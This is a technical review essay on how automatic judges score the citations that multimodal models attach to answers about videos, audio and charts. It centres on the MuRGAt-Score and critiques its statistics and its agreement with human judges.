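
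A more direct solution would be to score how closely a citation fits the evidence as well as whether it supports the answer. *SER* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this for boxes drawn on video frames. It trains a model to give an object, a box around it and a time. A second model scores whether the contents of the box support the correct answer and, separately, how tightly the box fits the object. The reward is the product of the two scores, so it is low for a huge box that happens to include the evidence.

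The method is weaker at checking times. It also multiplies the score by exp(−*d*²/8), where *d* is the distance in seconds between the time the model gives and the nearest frame it received. If the frames are one second apart, *d* is at most half a second and this factor is at least about 0.97, however far the given time is from the evidence. A wrong time therefore lowers the score noticeably only if the frame at that time fails to support the answer.

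MuRGAt's judge could check whether a cited time range is too long by testing each half separately. If either half still establishes the fact, the range was at least twice as long as necessary. A ten-minute range around a four-second remark could usually be halved several times and still establish the fact. Publishing the median length of the cited ranges next to the score would take less work and would at least show when a model cites whole recordings.

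By contrast, a citation that is slightly too short can lose all credit, as the song title cited as 0:06 did. Under temporal IoU, a range that covers half of the evidence still scores 0.5. MuRGAt's all-or-nothing verdict is reasonable when the missing second contains the decisive word, but it seems harsh when a reader playing the clip would just let it run a moment longer.

A test can easily allow for small timestamp errors. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026), which is about questions on live video, describes a check that slightly expands each evidence clip and merges clips that overlap. A model then has to recover the correct answer from those clips alone. A second of padding on each side would probably have included the song title. But too much padding would make the timestamps meaningless and help a model whose citations are consistently a few seconds off.

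### How often the judge is right

Wan and colleagues compared judge models' verdicts with human verdicts on 917 items. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F1, 73.1, when it described the evidence before giving its verdict in a fixed format. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.9 with a plain yes or no, and the researchers chose it for the pipeline because it costs less. Two Qwen3-Omni models scored 57.8 and 58.7.

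This F1 measures the judge's agreement with people, whereas the F1 in the MuRGAt formula measures a model's citations. The best judge's score of 73.1 probably means that between a fifth and a quarter of its verdicts differed from the human ones, though Wan and colleagues don't give enough detail to calculate the exact error rate. Two annotators gave the same verdict only 86.1% of the time, so a judge couldn't be expected to match human verdicts perfectly.

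With 917 items, the margin of error is about three points either way, and probably more because all the items come from answers to the same 20 questions. The difference between 73.1 and 72.9 is therefore too small to be meaningful. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3 Flash, which reached only 65.8 at best, is more likely to be real, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge.

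A smaller check gave a better result. Wan and colleagues re-judged 50 random verdicts from the pipeline themselves and agreed with 47 (94%). The three disagreements involved unclear time boundaries, such as a remark that ran across two cited clips. The test on 917 items is the better guide, because a sample of 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 99%, and it would be surprising if the judge agreed with people more often than people agree with each other.

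An error rate of a fifth or more makes any single verdict unreliable. It affects a model's average score less, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts partly cancel out. Average scores can therefore follow human scores much more closely than single verdicts do, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes with every model.

Martin and colleagues tested possible judges for MiRAGE on claims from WikiVideo. The video supported half of the claims, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On claims with visual support only, Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate of five models, at 79.6%. On claims with support in more than one modality, a small model called CLUE was the more accurate of the only two models tested, at 70.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, scored 22.1% on the visual claims. That is too far below 50% to be guessing, so perhaps it often failed to answer in the required form.

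These figures aren't comparable with MuRGAt's. MiRAGE's judges watched whole videos, and nothing in the videos supported the false claims. The test therefore shows whether a judge notices that a video contains no evidence for a claim, but not whether the judge would reject a true claim with the wrong timestamp.

### False claims that are easy to reject

The kind of false claim used in a test can change which model looks like the best judge. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) showed models 400 videos, each with one true statement and one false one, and asked which was true. In one example, the true statement was that some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. The false statement was either a denial (the phone never appears) or a changed detail (the jars are fully visible).

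When InternVL3.5-38B answered without writing out any reasoning, it chose the true statement over a denial 86.5% of the time. It still did so 74.6% of the time without the video, probably because a flat denial seems less plausible than a detailed description. When the false statement changed details instead, the model's accuracy was only about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B was less accurate against denials (66.6%) but more accurate against changed details (about 64%).

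Changed details matter more in practice than denials. Weng and Huang hand-labelled 100 wrong answers from another model and found that 73 had a wrong detail and 3 denied the event. They then used each judge to choose the best of five answers that this model had written for each video. Qwen's choices were right about 53% of the time and InternVL's about 48%, compared with 44% for always taking the first answer. Testing the judges only on denials would have favoured InternVL, even though it was worse at choosing answers.

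MuRGAt's test looks better in this respect because its 917 items come from real model responses and so contain mistakes that models make. But Wan and colleagues report a single F1 of 73.1 for all of them, which wouldn't show that a judge could be good at noticing a wrong colour and poor at noticing a wrong time.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably improve its judgments. In Wan and colleagues' test, reasoning in a fixed format raised Gemini 3 Pro's F1 by 3.3 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.1. Weng and Huang's results suggest that the benefit may depend on whether the model must first find the relevant event. When the frames clearly displayed every event, written reasoning raised three of four models' scores from below 10% to at least 70% on a hard test of tracking hidden objects. When the models first had to find the event in ordinary video, reasoning produced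 no significant gain and lowered two models' accuracy against denials by about 23 points. A model has less to search through in a short cited clip, so reasoning may help more with segment citations than with whole videos.

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) gives an extreme example of a bad judge, though it tested only 40 claims about one cartoon. Kumar showed a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, each claim with its cited frame and asked whether the frame supported the claim. The model rejected none of the 40, including invented ones. It accepted the claim that the car in the video was blue, although the frame contained no car.

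Kumar then had the model describe each frame without seeing the claim, and had a second model compare the description with the claim. A small chat model failed at this comparison, rejecting all 40 claims with a strict prompt and none with a softer one. A classifier trained to recognise entailment between texts did much better. It accepted all 19 claims that answered ordinary factual questions, and rejected 11 of the 14 that answered questions with a false premise. Kumar says the other three were true statements that avoided the premise. The paper reports this classifier's overall rejection rate inconsistently, as 68% in one table and 30% in another.

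The first failure probably had causes other than the direct question. The MuRGAt pipeline uses almost the same question with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers match human judgments far more often than accepting every claim would. Kumar's small model may be too weak for the task. Hiding the claim can also cause errors, because a short description of a frame leaves out most of its details, and the classifier may reject a true claim about one of them.

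### Controls for the judge

An F1 against human verdicts doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts depend on the cited seconds. A judge might accept a fact because it sounds plausible, or because it fits the general scene. Four changes to the input would help to find out:

- Shift each cited range by, say, 30 seconds and keep its length. The judge should now reject most of the facts it accepted before.
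- Replace the clip with a blank screen and silence. The judge should reject everything.
- Replace each range with the whole recording. Any rise in the score shows how much a model could gain from citing too widely.
- Keep the clip and change one detail of the fact, as Weng and Huang did. The judge should reject the new version.

The shift matters most for timed citations. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of facts at the cited times and 50% at the shifted times. Then the timestamps account for only 20 points of recall, and a model could have reached the other 50 with almost any timestamps.

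Neither Wan and colleagues nor Martin and colleagues report a control with shifted timestamps. Weng and Huang ran two related controls, one that removed the video and one that shuffled its frames. Shuffling changed accuracy by at most 5.6 points when the models answered directly, although 120 of the 400 questions were about the order of events. This suggests the judges made little use of frame order.

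An older experiment came close to testing the judgment itself. In *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked models to find an event in a video and then confirm that it happened in the range they had just given. Even when that range was right, most open models did no better than chance. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o gave consistent answers 62.4% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 65.8%. But Jung and colleagues created their false cases by changing the event's description rather than its time. They also moved events to other parts of the video, but only to test whether the models could still find them.

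In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) shifted time ranges away from the evidence and made them wider or narrower to check a measure of how much a model's answer depends on the range it names. They did not test a judge of citations. Their measure was highest when the range matched the evidence exactly, and fell when the range was shifted, too narrow or too wide. The MuRGAt formulas would miss a range that is too wide.

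Their experiments also show why a judge may be right to accept a fact cited at a shifted time. On four existing benchmarks, they took questions a model had answered correctly and deleted the marked evidence from the videos. The model still answered about 90% of the questions correctly. It could guess some answers from the wording, but in many cases the video must have contained other evidence.

To rule this out, Shu and colleagues built a set of 725 videos by inserting a clip of some action into an unrelated video. Human annotators checked that only the inserted clip could answer the question. Without the clip, the model's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These videos would suit a test of citation judges well, because each correct answer could become a fact with a known time range, and a judge that accepted any other part of the video as support would be wrong.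 The questions depend only on the picture, so a test for speech would need similar videos with inserted remarks.

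## Citations to sound, images and charts

A citation to speech needs a time range that covers every word the claim depends on. A citation to a visible object needs only one moment, which can be any moment when a viewer can see the object, but an action, such as drawing a curve, needs a range. A citation to a chart also needs a moment, but to check a value without searching the whole chart, the reader also has to know which bar or line shows it and which axis gives the scale.

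MuRGAt requires a modality and a time for all of these. That is enough for speech and for most objects, but not for charts.

### Why sound citations score lower

Wan and colleagues report citation precision separately for each modality. These percentages are for models that cited as they answered. The last three models process pictures but not sound.

| Model | WorldSense: picture | WorldSense: sound | Video-MMMU: picture | Video-MMMU: sound |
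|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8 | 52.0 | 77.7 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 58.4 | 71.4 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.4 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 65.1 | 53.1 | 30.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 65.3 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 68.1 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 77.0 | 51.9 | 36.8 | 20.6 |
| Molmo2 | 57.4 | 45.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |

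Every model did better with pictures than with sound on both datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 19 points on WorldSense's everyday videos and 37 points on Video-MMMU's lectures.

Picture citations are easier to get right, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that models process sound less accurately than images. A slide may stay on screen for a minute, so a picture citation that is ten seconds off often still passes, while a speech citation with the same error points to a different sentence. This could also explain why all three Gemini models scored higher for pictures but lower for sound on the lectures than on the everyday videos. Comparing speech with brief visual events, such as gestures, would be fairer.

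The rule that every fact keeps all of its sentence's citations may add to the gap. For example, a sentence might cite both picture and sound for the sales manager's red jacket, her pointing and her remark. The picture supports two of these three facts and the sound supports one, so precision is 67% for the picture and 33% for the sound. Descriptions of people and objects split into many small facts, so the rule probably lowers precision more for sound than for pictures. It can't be the whole cause, because the Qwen3-Omni models rarely put several citations in one sentence and still had gaps of 12 and 14 points on WorldSense.

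Sound alone also often fails to identify the speaker, so a strict judge may reject a fact about what "the sales manager" says. The judge itself may be less accurate on audio. Wan and colleagues report its accuracy only for both modalities together, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

### Models that cite sound they can't hear

Qwen3-VL-Thinking has no audio input, but 185 of its 586 citations on Video-MMMU (31.6%) were to sound. The share was 36.2% for Molmo2, which also has no audio input, when it added citations after writing its answers. Every model's prompt includes an instruction to listen to the audio and examples of correctly formatted audio citations, which probably encourages such citations.

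More surprisingly, many of these citations passed. Qwen3-VL-Instruct scored 58.5% on its 58 sound citations for WorldSense, above Gemini 2.5 Flash and marginally above every other model that can hear. The ranking means little, because the margin of error would be about 13 points either way even if all 58 citations were independent. They probably aren't, since the count seems to include a citation once for every fact it is attached to. At about 3.4 facts per sentence, 58 citations could come from fewer than 20 sentences. The percentages also seem to be averages over responses, since Qwen3-VL-Instruct scored 1.8% on Video-MMMU, where a single success among its 18 sound citations would be 5.6%. And a model that rarely cites sound may do so only in the easiest cases, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash made 1,760 sound citations.

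But the three models without hearing scored between 45% and 59% for sound on WorldSense, and the five with hearing scored between 51% and 58%. A small sample can't explain all of that, since Molmo2 alone had 406 sound citations. There are at least four possible explanations, none of which Wan and colleagues tested:

- **Subtitles.** A video often displays the words that somebody is speaking. (In WikiVideo, on-screen text supported even more facts than sound did.) A model that reads a caption can cite the sound at the same second and be right. If this is the cause, blurring the text should lower the score.
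- **Visible speech.** A man who moves his lips at a microphone is probably speaking, and a guitarist on a stage is probably playing. To test this, researchers could separate claims that somebody spoke from claims about what the person said.
- **Guessing.** A question about a high note suggests that somebody sings or plays one. A model that received only the question and its options would show how much it can guess.
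- **A lenient judge.** The judge may accept a plausible claim without finding it in the clip. Replacing the clip with silence would test this.

On the lectures in Video-MMMU, the models that can't process audio scored 1.8% to 20.6% for sound, while the Gemini models scored 40.5% to 45.7%. A judge that accepted almost anything wouldn't give such low scores. Visible speech and guessing seem to explain the results better, because a viewer can often see that somebody is talking but can't see how a lecturer defines a term. The two Qwen3-Omni models can process audio, but they did no better on the lectures than the models that can't.

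The sound score on WorldSense is therefore a poor measure of whether a model uses the audio. A developer could measure this better by muting the sound and checking how far the same model's score falls.

### A claim that needs two bars and an axis

If the vertical axis of the chart in the sales video starts at 10 million instead of zero, the 2025 bar (40 million) is three times as tall as the 2024 bar (20 million), although sales only doubled.

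Suppose two models describe the same bar chart. One reads the axis and writes, "Sales doubled between 2024 and 2025 (visual, 1:10)." The other compares the heights of the bars and writes, "Sales tripled between 2024 and 2025 (visual, 1:10)." A good judge would reject the second claim, but neither the reader nor the developer could tell from the identical citations what went wrong.

The evidence for the correct claim is the 2024 bar, the 2025 bar and the axis. A strict annotator would add the two year labels. If each model also had to mark the parts it relied on, the second might mark only the bars, and the unmarked axis would suggest why it made the mistake. The marks wouldn't prove that a model read the parts correctly, so it should also state the two values for the judge to check.

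To check a citation to a marked region of a chart, a judge needs the whole chart, with the marks showing where to look. A remark in a four-second clip is usually intelligible without the rest of the recording, but a bar's value can't be read without the rest of the chart.

### Marking the bars

Several benchmarks test whether a model can mark evidence in a still chart. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 1,244 questions about bar, line and pie charts. The model receives a chart and an answer, and must find the bars, points or sectors that support the answer. For about three quarters of the questions, GPT-4o used the data behind the chart to propose which elements should count as correct, and people then checked that these were relevant and complete.

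Their own method, also called ChartLens, has three steps:

1. Image-processing software finds the bars, sectors and lines in the chart.
2. It puts a labelled mark on each one.
3. GPT-4o picks the marks that support the answer.

For bars and sectors, a prediction counts only if its IoU with the correct region, measured by area instead of time, is at least 0.9. On bar charts from real publications, ChartLens, which has GPT-4o choose among marked regions, had an F1 of 64.1. GPT-4o's F1 was 7.8 when it had to write the box coordinates itself. Because GPT-4o made the choice both times, most of its failures without the marks probably came from drawing the box rather than from choosing the bar. The threshold is strict for thin shapes. For a bar 50 pixels wide, a box of the right size placed three pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 47/53, or 0.89, and fails.

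For line charts, Suri and colleagues report the share of correct points that fall inside the region a model marks, and the share of the chart that region covers. On one set of charts, LISA, a segmentation model, caught 94.6% of the points, but its regions covered 63.2% of the chart on average. ChartLens caught 59.1% and covered 1.3%. Readers can use the coverage figure to spot a model that marks nearly everything, but they can't use MuRGAt's precision to spot citations with overly long time ranges.

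ChartLens doesn't handle labels, titles or other text. In the sales example, a model that marked the two bars but not the axis would get a full score.

*RefChartQA* (2025) describes a much larger dataset of 73,702 questions, for which a model must give the answer and the boxes together. Most of the annotation was automatic. Software matched words in the question to the chart's data, or followed a short program that computed the answer, and GPT-4o-mini handled some of the harder cases. One metric counts a question as correct only if every box is right, at an IoU of at least 0.5.

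After training on this data, the best model, TinyChart, got all the boxes right for 84.3% of machine-written questions, most of which need one element, and for 49.4% of questions written by people. Some of the human-written questions can reasonably be marked in more than one way. If the question is which category contributes most to a stacked bar, one annotator might mark the legend entry and another the whole bar.

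Correct boxes didn't guarantee a correct answer. Asked for the sum of the two smallest expenses on a chart, TinyChart marked the right elements but answered 1,093.8 million euros instead of 1,143.8 million. On the human-written questions, learning to draw boxes raised TinyChart's accuracy from 59.0% to 76.4% when it answered directly, but lowered that of another model, ChartGemma, from 82.5% to 71.2%.

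### Marking everything the answer depends on

*DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also counts axes, labels and legends as evidence. Its test set has 2,445 questions about charts, maps, circuits and other diagrams. A model receives the question and the correct answer, and must box the smallest set of regions needed to verify the answer. If "sales doubled" required three regions, boxing only the two bars would give a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8.

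In practice, models scored far lower. On charts, Kimi K2.5's best F1 was 11.8 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6's was 9.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 9.2. All three models now have newer successors. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to list the evidence before drawing boxes lowered its F1 from 9.0 to 2.4, while asking it to check its boxes afterwards raised it only from 9.0 to 9.3. The models did better on a measure that uses only the best-matching pair of boxes, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 35.7. So they often found one relevant part, at least roughly, and missed the others.

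These scores probably understate how often the models identified the right evidence. Axis labels and legend entries are small, so a slightly misplaced box can miss them, and the ChartLens results suggest that a model can identify the right bar but fail to give its coordinates. Human annotators didn't fully agree on the evidence either. On 100 chart questions, Iyengar and colleagues found 87% agreement on whether the marks covered the whole chain of reasoning.

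Other benchmarks have different rules about what to mark. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) tests questions about business dashboards and requires exactly one box, which must leave out neighbouring bars and axis labels. This works for a question about the second-largest bar, but it would prevent a model from marking both sales bars. *LongChart VQA* (2026) tests questions that draw on several charts and requires an answer and the supporting regions in each image. A box that is correct in one benchmark can be wrong in another, so their scores aren't comparable.

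For recordings, naming the parts in words might be better, as in (visual, 1:10, bars for 2024 and 2025, vertical axis). A reader could find them easily, and a model wouldn't lose marks for a box that is three pixels off. Words work less well for an unlabelled point in a crowded scatter plot, which would still need a box.

### Whether a model notices a changed chart

All this matters less if a judge can reliably tell when a chart contradicts a claim. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with claims from 180 published papers. Most claims are paired with both the original figure or table, which supports the claim, and a copy that annotators edited so that it no longer does. In figures, the annotators swapped legend entries, flipped graphs or changed bar heights. Because the claim stays the same, a model can't spot a false case from its wording. The benchmark doesn't ask the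 model to mark any region.

The main measure, pair accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the verdicts on both versions are right, so guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini scored 65.6% on tables and 53.3% on figures. On a different measure, macro-F1, it scored 75.4 on the figures, while people scored 89.6 on a sample of 35.

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition on slightly revised data. The two best systems reached a pair accuracy of 98.1% by comparing the two versions of each figure or table. This makes the task much easier, because a system that knows only one version supports the claim can focus on where the two differ. The best system that judged each version alone reached 73.8%. One team also tested newer models on the development set without the comparison, and Claude Fable 5 reached 74.4%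 and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.2%. On a nearly identical set, o4-mini had already reached 68.2%.

A citation judge has the harder task because it receives one chart and nothing to compare it with. MuRGAt's judge has the one advantage of checking short atomic facts, whereas the claims in SciClaimEval average about 26 words. Still, these results are a reason to doubt a judge's verdict on a chart when the claim depends on a legend or the height of one bar. Researchers could test MuRGAt's judge the same way, by swapping two labels in the cited frame and checking whether its verdict changes.

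Linking each part of a claim to the chart doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts. *SciLens* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into parts, ties each one to panels, axes, legends or trends, and accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every central part. Its pair accuracy on the SciClaimEval development set was 63.1%, lower than o4-mini's with an ordinary prompt. The links would still help a person find the error in a wrong verdict.

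### Elements in photographs

Photographs raise a similar problem, because a citation to a picture of a church doesn't show whether a claim about its bell tower came from the picture or from the model's training. Most systems cite a picture without identifying the relevant part. For example, the method Tran and colleagues propose for long documents cites text in passages of 144 tokens, or roughly 100 words, but cites images only as a whole.

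In *From Scenes to Elements*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,422 photographs of 71 landmarks in Macau. Each landmark has a list of notable elements, such as a bell tower, with a written description of each. On average, a photograph shows only 34% of its landmark's elements. The model has to describe the visible elements without mentioning the rest.

Their system, GranuRAG, first uses a detector to draw boxes around likely elements. A multimodal model then compares each box with the descriptions and discards it if none fits. A model writes the answer using only the elements that remain. In principle, a reader can trace each statement to a box and a description, and a developer can see which step failed. For instance, if the bell tower is missing from the answer, the developer can check whether the detector drew a box around it.

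Three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100, mostly for coverage and faithfulness. GranuRAG improved the results of every model that Chen and colleagues tried:

| Model | Photograph and full list of elements | With step-by-step reasoning | GranuRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 64.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 54.7 | 74.1 | 83.9 |

These are older models, and newer ones may need less help. The scores measure the text, not the boxes, so a system could draw a box around a chimney and still describe the bell tower correctly. GranuRAG also starts with a short list of elements that might be in the picture, averaging 3.6 per landmark. A model citing an unfamiliar video has no such list and must determine what counts as an element.

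## Checking the automatic score against human judgment

Wan and colleagues tested the MuRGAt-Score by having people carry out its steps by hand on 80 responses. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3-Omni models) wrote these responses to the same 20 questions, ten from WorldSense and ten from Video-MMMU.

The annotators edited lists of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had drafted. Then, for each fact in turn, they decided whether a viewer could check it, whether the cited clips together established it, and which of those clips were needed to do so. The interface showed these questions one after another so that the annotator still had the fact in mind when playing the clips.

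Annotators agreed on whether a fact was supported 86.1% of the time, though they often disagreed about which facts were checkable. Liu and colleagues reported 82.2% agreement in their study of search engines. If half the facts were supported, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 86.1% is a fairly solid basis for a comparison.

Each response then has a human coverage, precision, recall and MuRGAt-Score, along with the pipeline's own version of each.

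### Three correlations

Three common measures show how closely two sets of scores agree, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one score is plotted against the other. Spearman correlation does the same with the ranks of the scores. Kendall correlation is the share of response pairs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

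Here are four invented responses. People and the pipeline agree exactly on coverage, but their F1 scores for citation quality are unrelated.

| Response | Coverage | F1, people | F1, pipeline | Score, people | Score, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

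The Pearson correlation is 0 between the two F1 columns and 0.89 between the two final scores. Only one of the six pairs (A and B) is in the wrong order, so the final scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.80 and a Kendall correlation of 0.67. A pipeline that cannot tell whether citations support their claims can therefore still produce final scores that correlate well with human scores, if coverage varies a lot.

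### How much of the agreement is coverage

Wan and colleagues report these Pearson correlations with human scores. The first three rows are simpler methods that prompt Gemini 3 Pro to give scores directly.

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from 1 to 5 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Three scores for the response | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
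| Three scores for each sentence | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| MuRGAt pipeline | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The full score reaches 0.86, far above the 0.58 of the best simple judge. But the pipeline's advantage is much smaller for recall (0.59 against 0.50), which measures whether the cited clips support the facts. Even if all 80 responses were independent, the range of error around 0.59 would be about 0.43 to 0.72. That range includes 0.50, so the study doesn't clearly show that the pipeline is better at judging support than a single prompt applied to each sentence.

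It is possible to estimate how much coverage contributes to the 0.86. Suppose that coverage and F1 vary independently, that the pipeline measures coverage perfectly, and that its F1 has a correlation of ρ with the human F1. If coverage accounts for a share *w* of the variation in the full score, then

correlation of the full score ≈ *w* + (1 − *w*)ρ

The correlation for F1 isn't published, but it is probably close to those for precision and recall, say 0.62. Then *w* has to be about 0.63 to give a correlation of 0.86, which means nearly two thirds of the variation in the full score would come from coverage. The real responses won't fit these assumptions exactly. For example, both people and the pipeline give a score of zero to a response without any citations, which raises the correlation even though neither has to judge any evidence.

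Coverage is also the easiest part to get right. A short program can find the citations because they are in a fixed format, and people classed nearly all the sentences as verifiable. Dividing the number of cited sentences by the total number of sentences might therefore come close to 0.97 without a judge model. Wan and colleagues don't report this baseline. It would be a more demanding comparison than the prompted judges, which had to estimate a count.

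Wan and colleagues' claim, in a summary for general readers, that their tool "matches human judgment closely" holds for identifying which sentences have citations, but less well for judging citation quality. The correlation between automatic and human recall is 0.59, so automatic recall accounts for about a third of the variation in human recall.

The 0.59 is also lower than the judge's accuracy on single facts would lead one to expect, since mistakes in both directions should partly cancel within a response. Suppose two scorers disagree at random on a share *d* of the facts, each response has *k* facts, and recall has a standard deviation of σ across responses. Then

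correlation of recall ≈ 1 − *d* / (2*k*σ²)

With ten facts per response and σ = 0.3, the scores of two people who disagree on 13.9% of facts should correlate at about 0.92. A judge that disagrees with people on a quarter of the facts should still reach about 0.86. The most likely reason for the much lower figure is that the judge's mistakes come in clusters. All the facts from one sentence share the same clips, so misreading one clip can lead to several wrong judgments. Mistakes in the filtering and splitting would also lower the correlation.

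### How firm the 0.86 is

Wan and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.844 and used a bootstrap to estimate its margin of error. They drew 80 responses at random from the original 80, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlation. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.737 to 0.911. They gave no such interval for precision or recall.

They also drew smaller samples. The median correlation was 0.841 with 30 responses, 0.842 with 50 and 0.843 with 80, though the interval at 30 responses was much wider, from 0.642 to 0.940. They take the stable median as a sign that 80 responses are enough. But random subsamples of any dataset have about the same correlation as the whole, on average, so the median would be stable even if the 80 responses were unrepresentative.

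That wider interval may be more realistic, because the 80 responses aren't independent. Each question has four responses, and if the judge can't read a graph in the lecture, it may get all four wrong because of that one graph. At worst, the 80 responses carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. The bootstrap should therefore resample questions and keep each question's four responses together. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) handles a similar problem this way. It re-scores citations by 91 systems on 200 questions about long visual documents, and resamples the questions to find its margins of error.

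Differences in average score between models and datasets may also raise the correlation. The average human score was 59.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on WorldSense but only 5.6 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct on Video-MMMU. If scores for the same model and dataset have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, a metric that ignored the citations and gave every response the average for its model and dataset would have a correlation of about 0.5 with human scores, which is as good as most of the prompted judges. Comparing only responses to the same question would remove the effect of differences between datasets.

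Another possible source of bias is that Wan and colleagues chose the judge model for each step by its accuracy on labels from these same 80 responses. Selecting and evaluating models on the same data tends to overstate their performance. The effect is probably small here, since the chosen combination didn't have the highest correlation with human judgment. Using Gemini 3 Pro for every step gave a Pearson correlation of 0.879, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 0.830. But all the combinations used the same questions and similar prompts, so only testing on new questions would show how well the pipeline works elsewhere.

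In a spot-check, Wan and colleagues agreed with 47 of 50 verdicts on support, but this doesn't settle whether the automatic score matches human judgment. They were checking their own system, and because they looked at single verdicts, the check gives little evidence about whether mistakes cluster within responses.

### Whether Gemini judges favour Gemini models

Two of the four models in the study are Gemini models, and Gemini models also do all the judging. To see whether this matters, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 do the filtering and splitting. The Pearson correlation fell to 0.757, and the Spearman correlation was 0.776, with an interval from 0.641 to 0.868, so the drop could be partly chance. GPT-5.2 was also at a disadvantage because the human lists of facts began as Gemini drafts.

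This test leaves out the step where favouritism would do most harm, because a Gemini model still decided whether each clip supported each fact.

The average scores provide better evidence. Across the two datasets, people's scores averaged 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 33.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.5 for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking and 16.5 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct. The pipeline ranked the four models in the same order, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time (1 in 24). The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 23.4 points for the pipeline and 24.4 for people. A judge that favoured Gemini would have widened the gap, so this is evidence against a large bias.

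Wan and colleagues also point out that Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, gave its own answers a lower average score (40.0) than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash (44.7). This isn't evidence that the judge is impartial, because people also gave Gemini 3 Pro a lower average, and by a wider margin. Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers 7.0 points higher than people did, but scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers only about 3.8 points higher. With 20 responses per model, that three-point difference could easily be chance.

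### Scores that are too high

A correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high overall. If the pipeline added 20 points to every response's score, all three correlations would stay the same.

The automatic score may overstate recall considerably on lectures. The table compares human-judged recall on the 20 annotated questions with the pipeline's recall on a larger set of other questions from the same two datasets.

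| Model | WorldSense: people | WorldSense: pipeline | Video-MMMU: people | Video-MMMU: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8 | 67.0 | 32.5 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35.4 | 53.7 | 14.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 41.2 | 56.4 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

For Gemini 3 Pro on lectures, people found that the citations supported about a quarter of the facts, while the pipeline's figure was nearly three quarters. The questions behind the two figures differ, and an average over ten questions has a margin of error of perhaps 20 points either way, but that isn't enough to explain a gap of 46 points. The ten lecture questions may have been unusually hard to cite, which would affect both Gemini models. But the pipeline's coverage scores were within nine points of the human ones for every model on both datasets, so only the judgment of support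 changed this much.

If the judge really is this lenient on lectures, the pipeline's Video-MMMU scores for the Gemini models are much too high. Wan and colleagues have both human and automatic scores for the same 80 responses, so they could easily check this and publish the two averages for each dataset.

### Figures that don't fit together

Errors in the tables could also account for some of the gap. Several of the human results in the latest version of the paper are inconsistent:

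- The main table of human results has a column called "Attribution", which the paper defines as F1. Its eight values are the same as the recall values in the appendix, where F1 is different.
- In the appendix, each model has exactly the same precision on both datasets. For Qwen3-Omni-Thinking it is 67.4 on WorldSense and 67.4 on Video-MMMU. This is very unlikely with different videos and questions.
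- Qwen3-Omni-Instruct has a precision of 49.1 and a recall of 14.9 on Video-MMMU. Only 5 of its 136 sentences have more than one citation, and for a fact with one citation, precision and recall are equal. The two figures can hardly both be right unless the averages treat uncited responses differently.
- The accuracy figures include 56.0% and 67.4%, which are impossible with ten questions. They probably come from a larger set.
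- The introduction gives Pearson correlations of 0.84 for the pipeline and 0.59 for the best simple judge. These match the Spearman correlations in the appendix, and the Pearson ones are 0.86 and 0.58.

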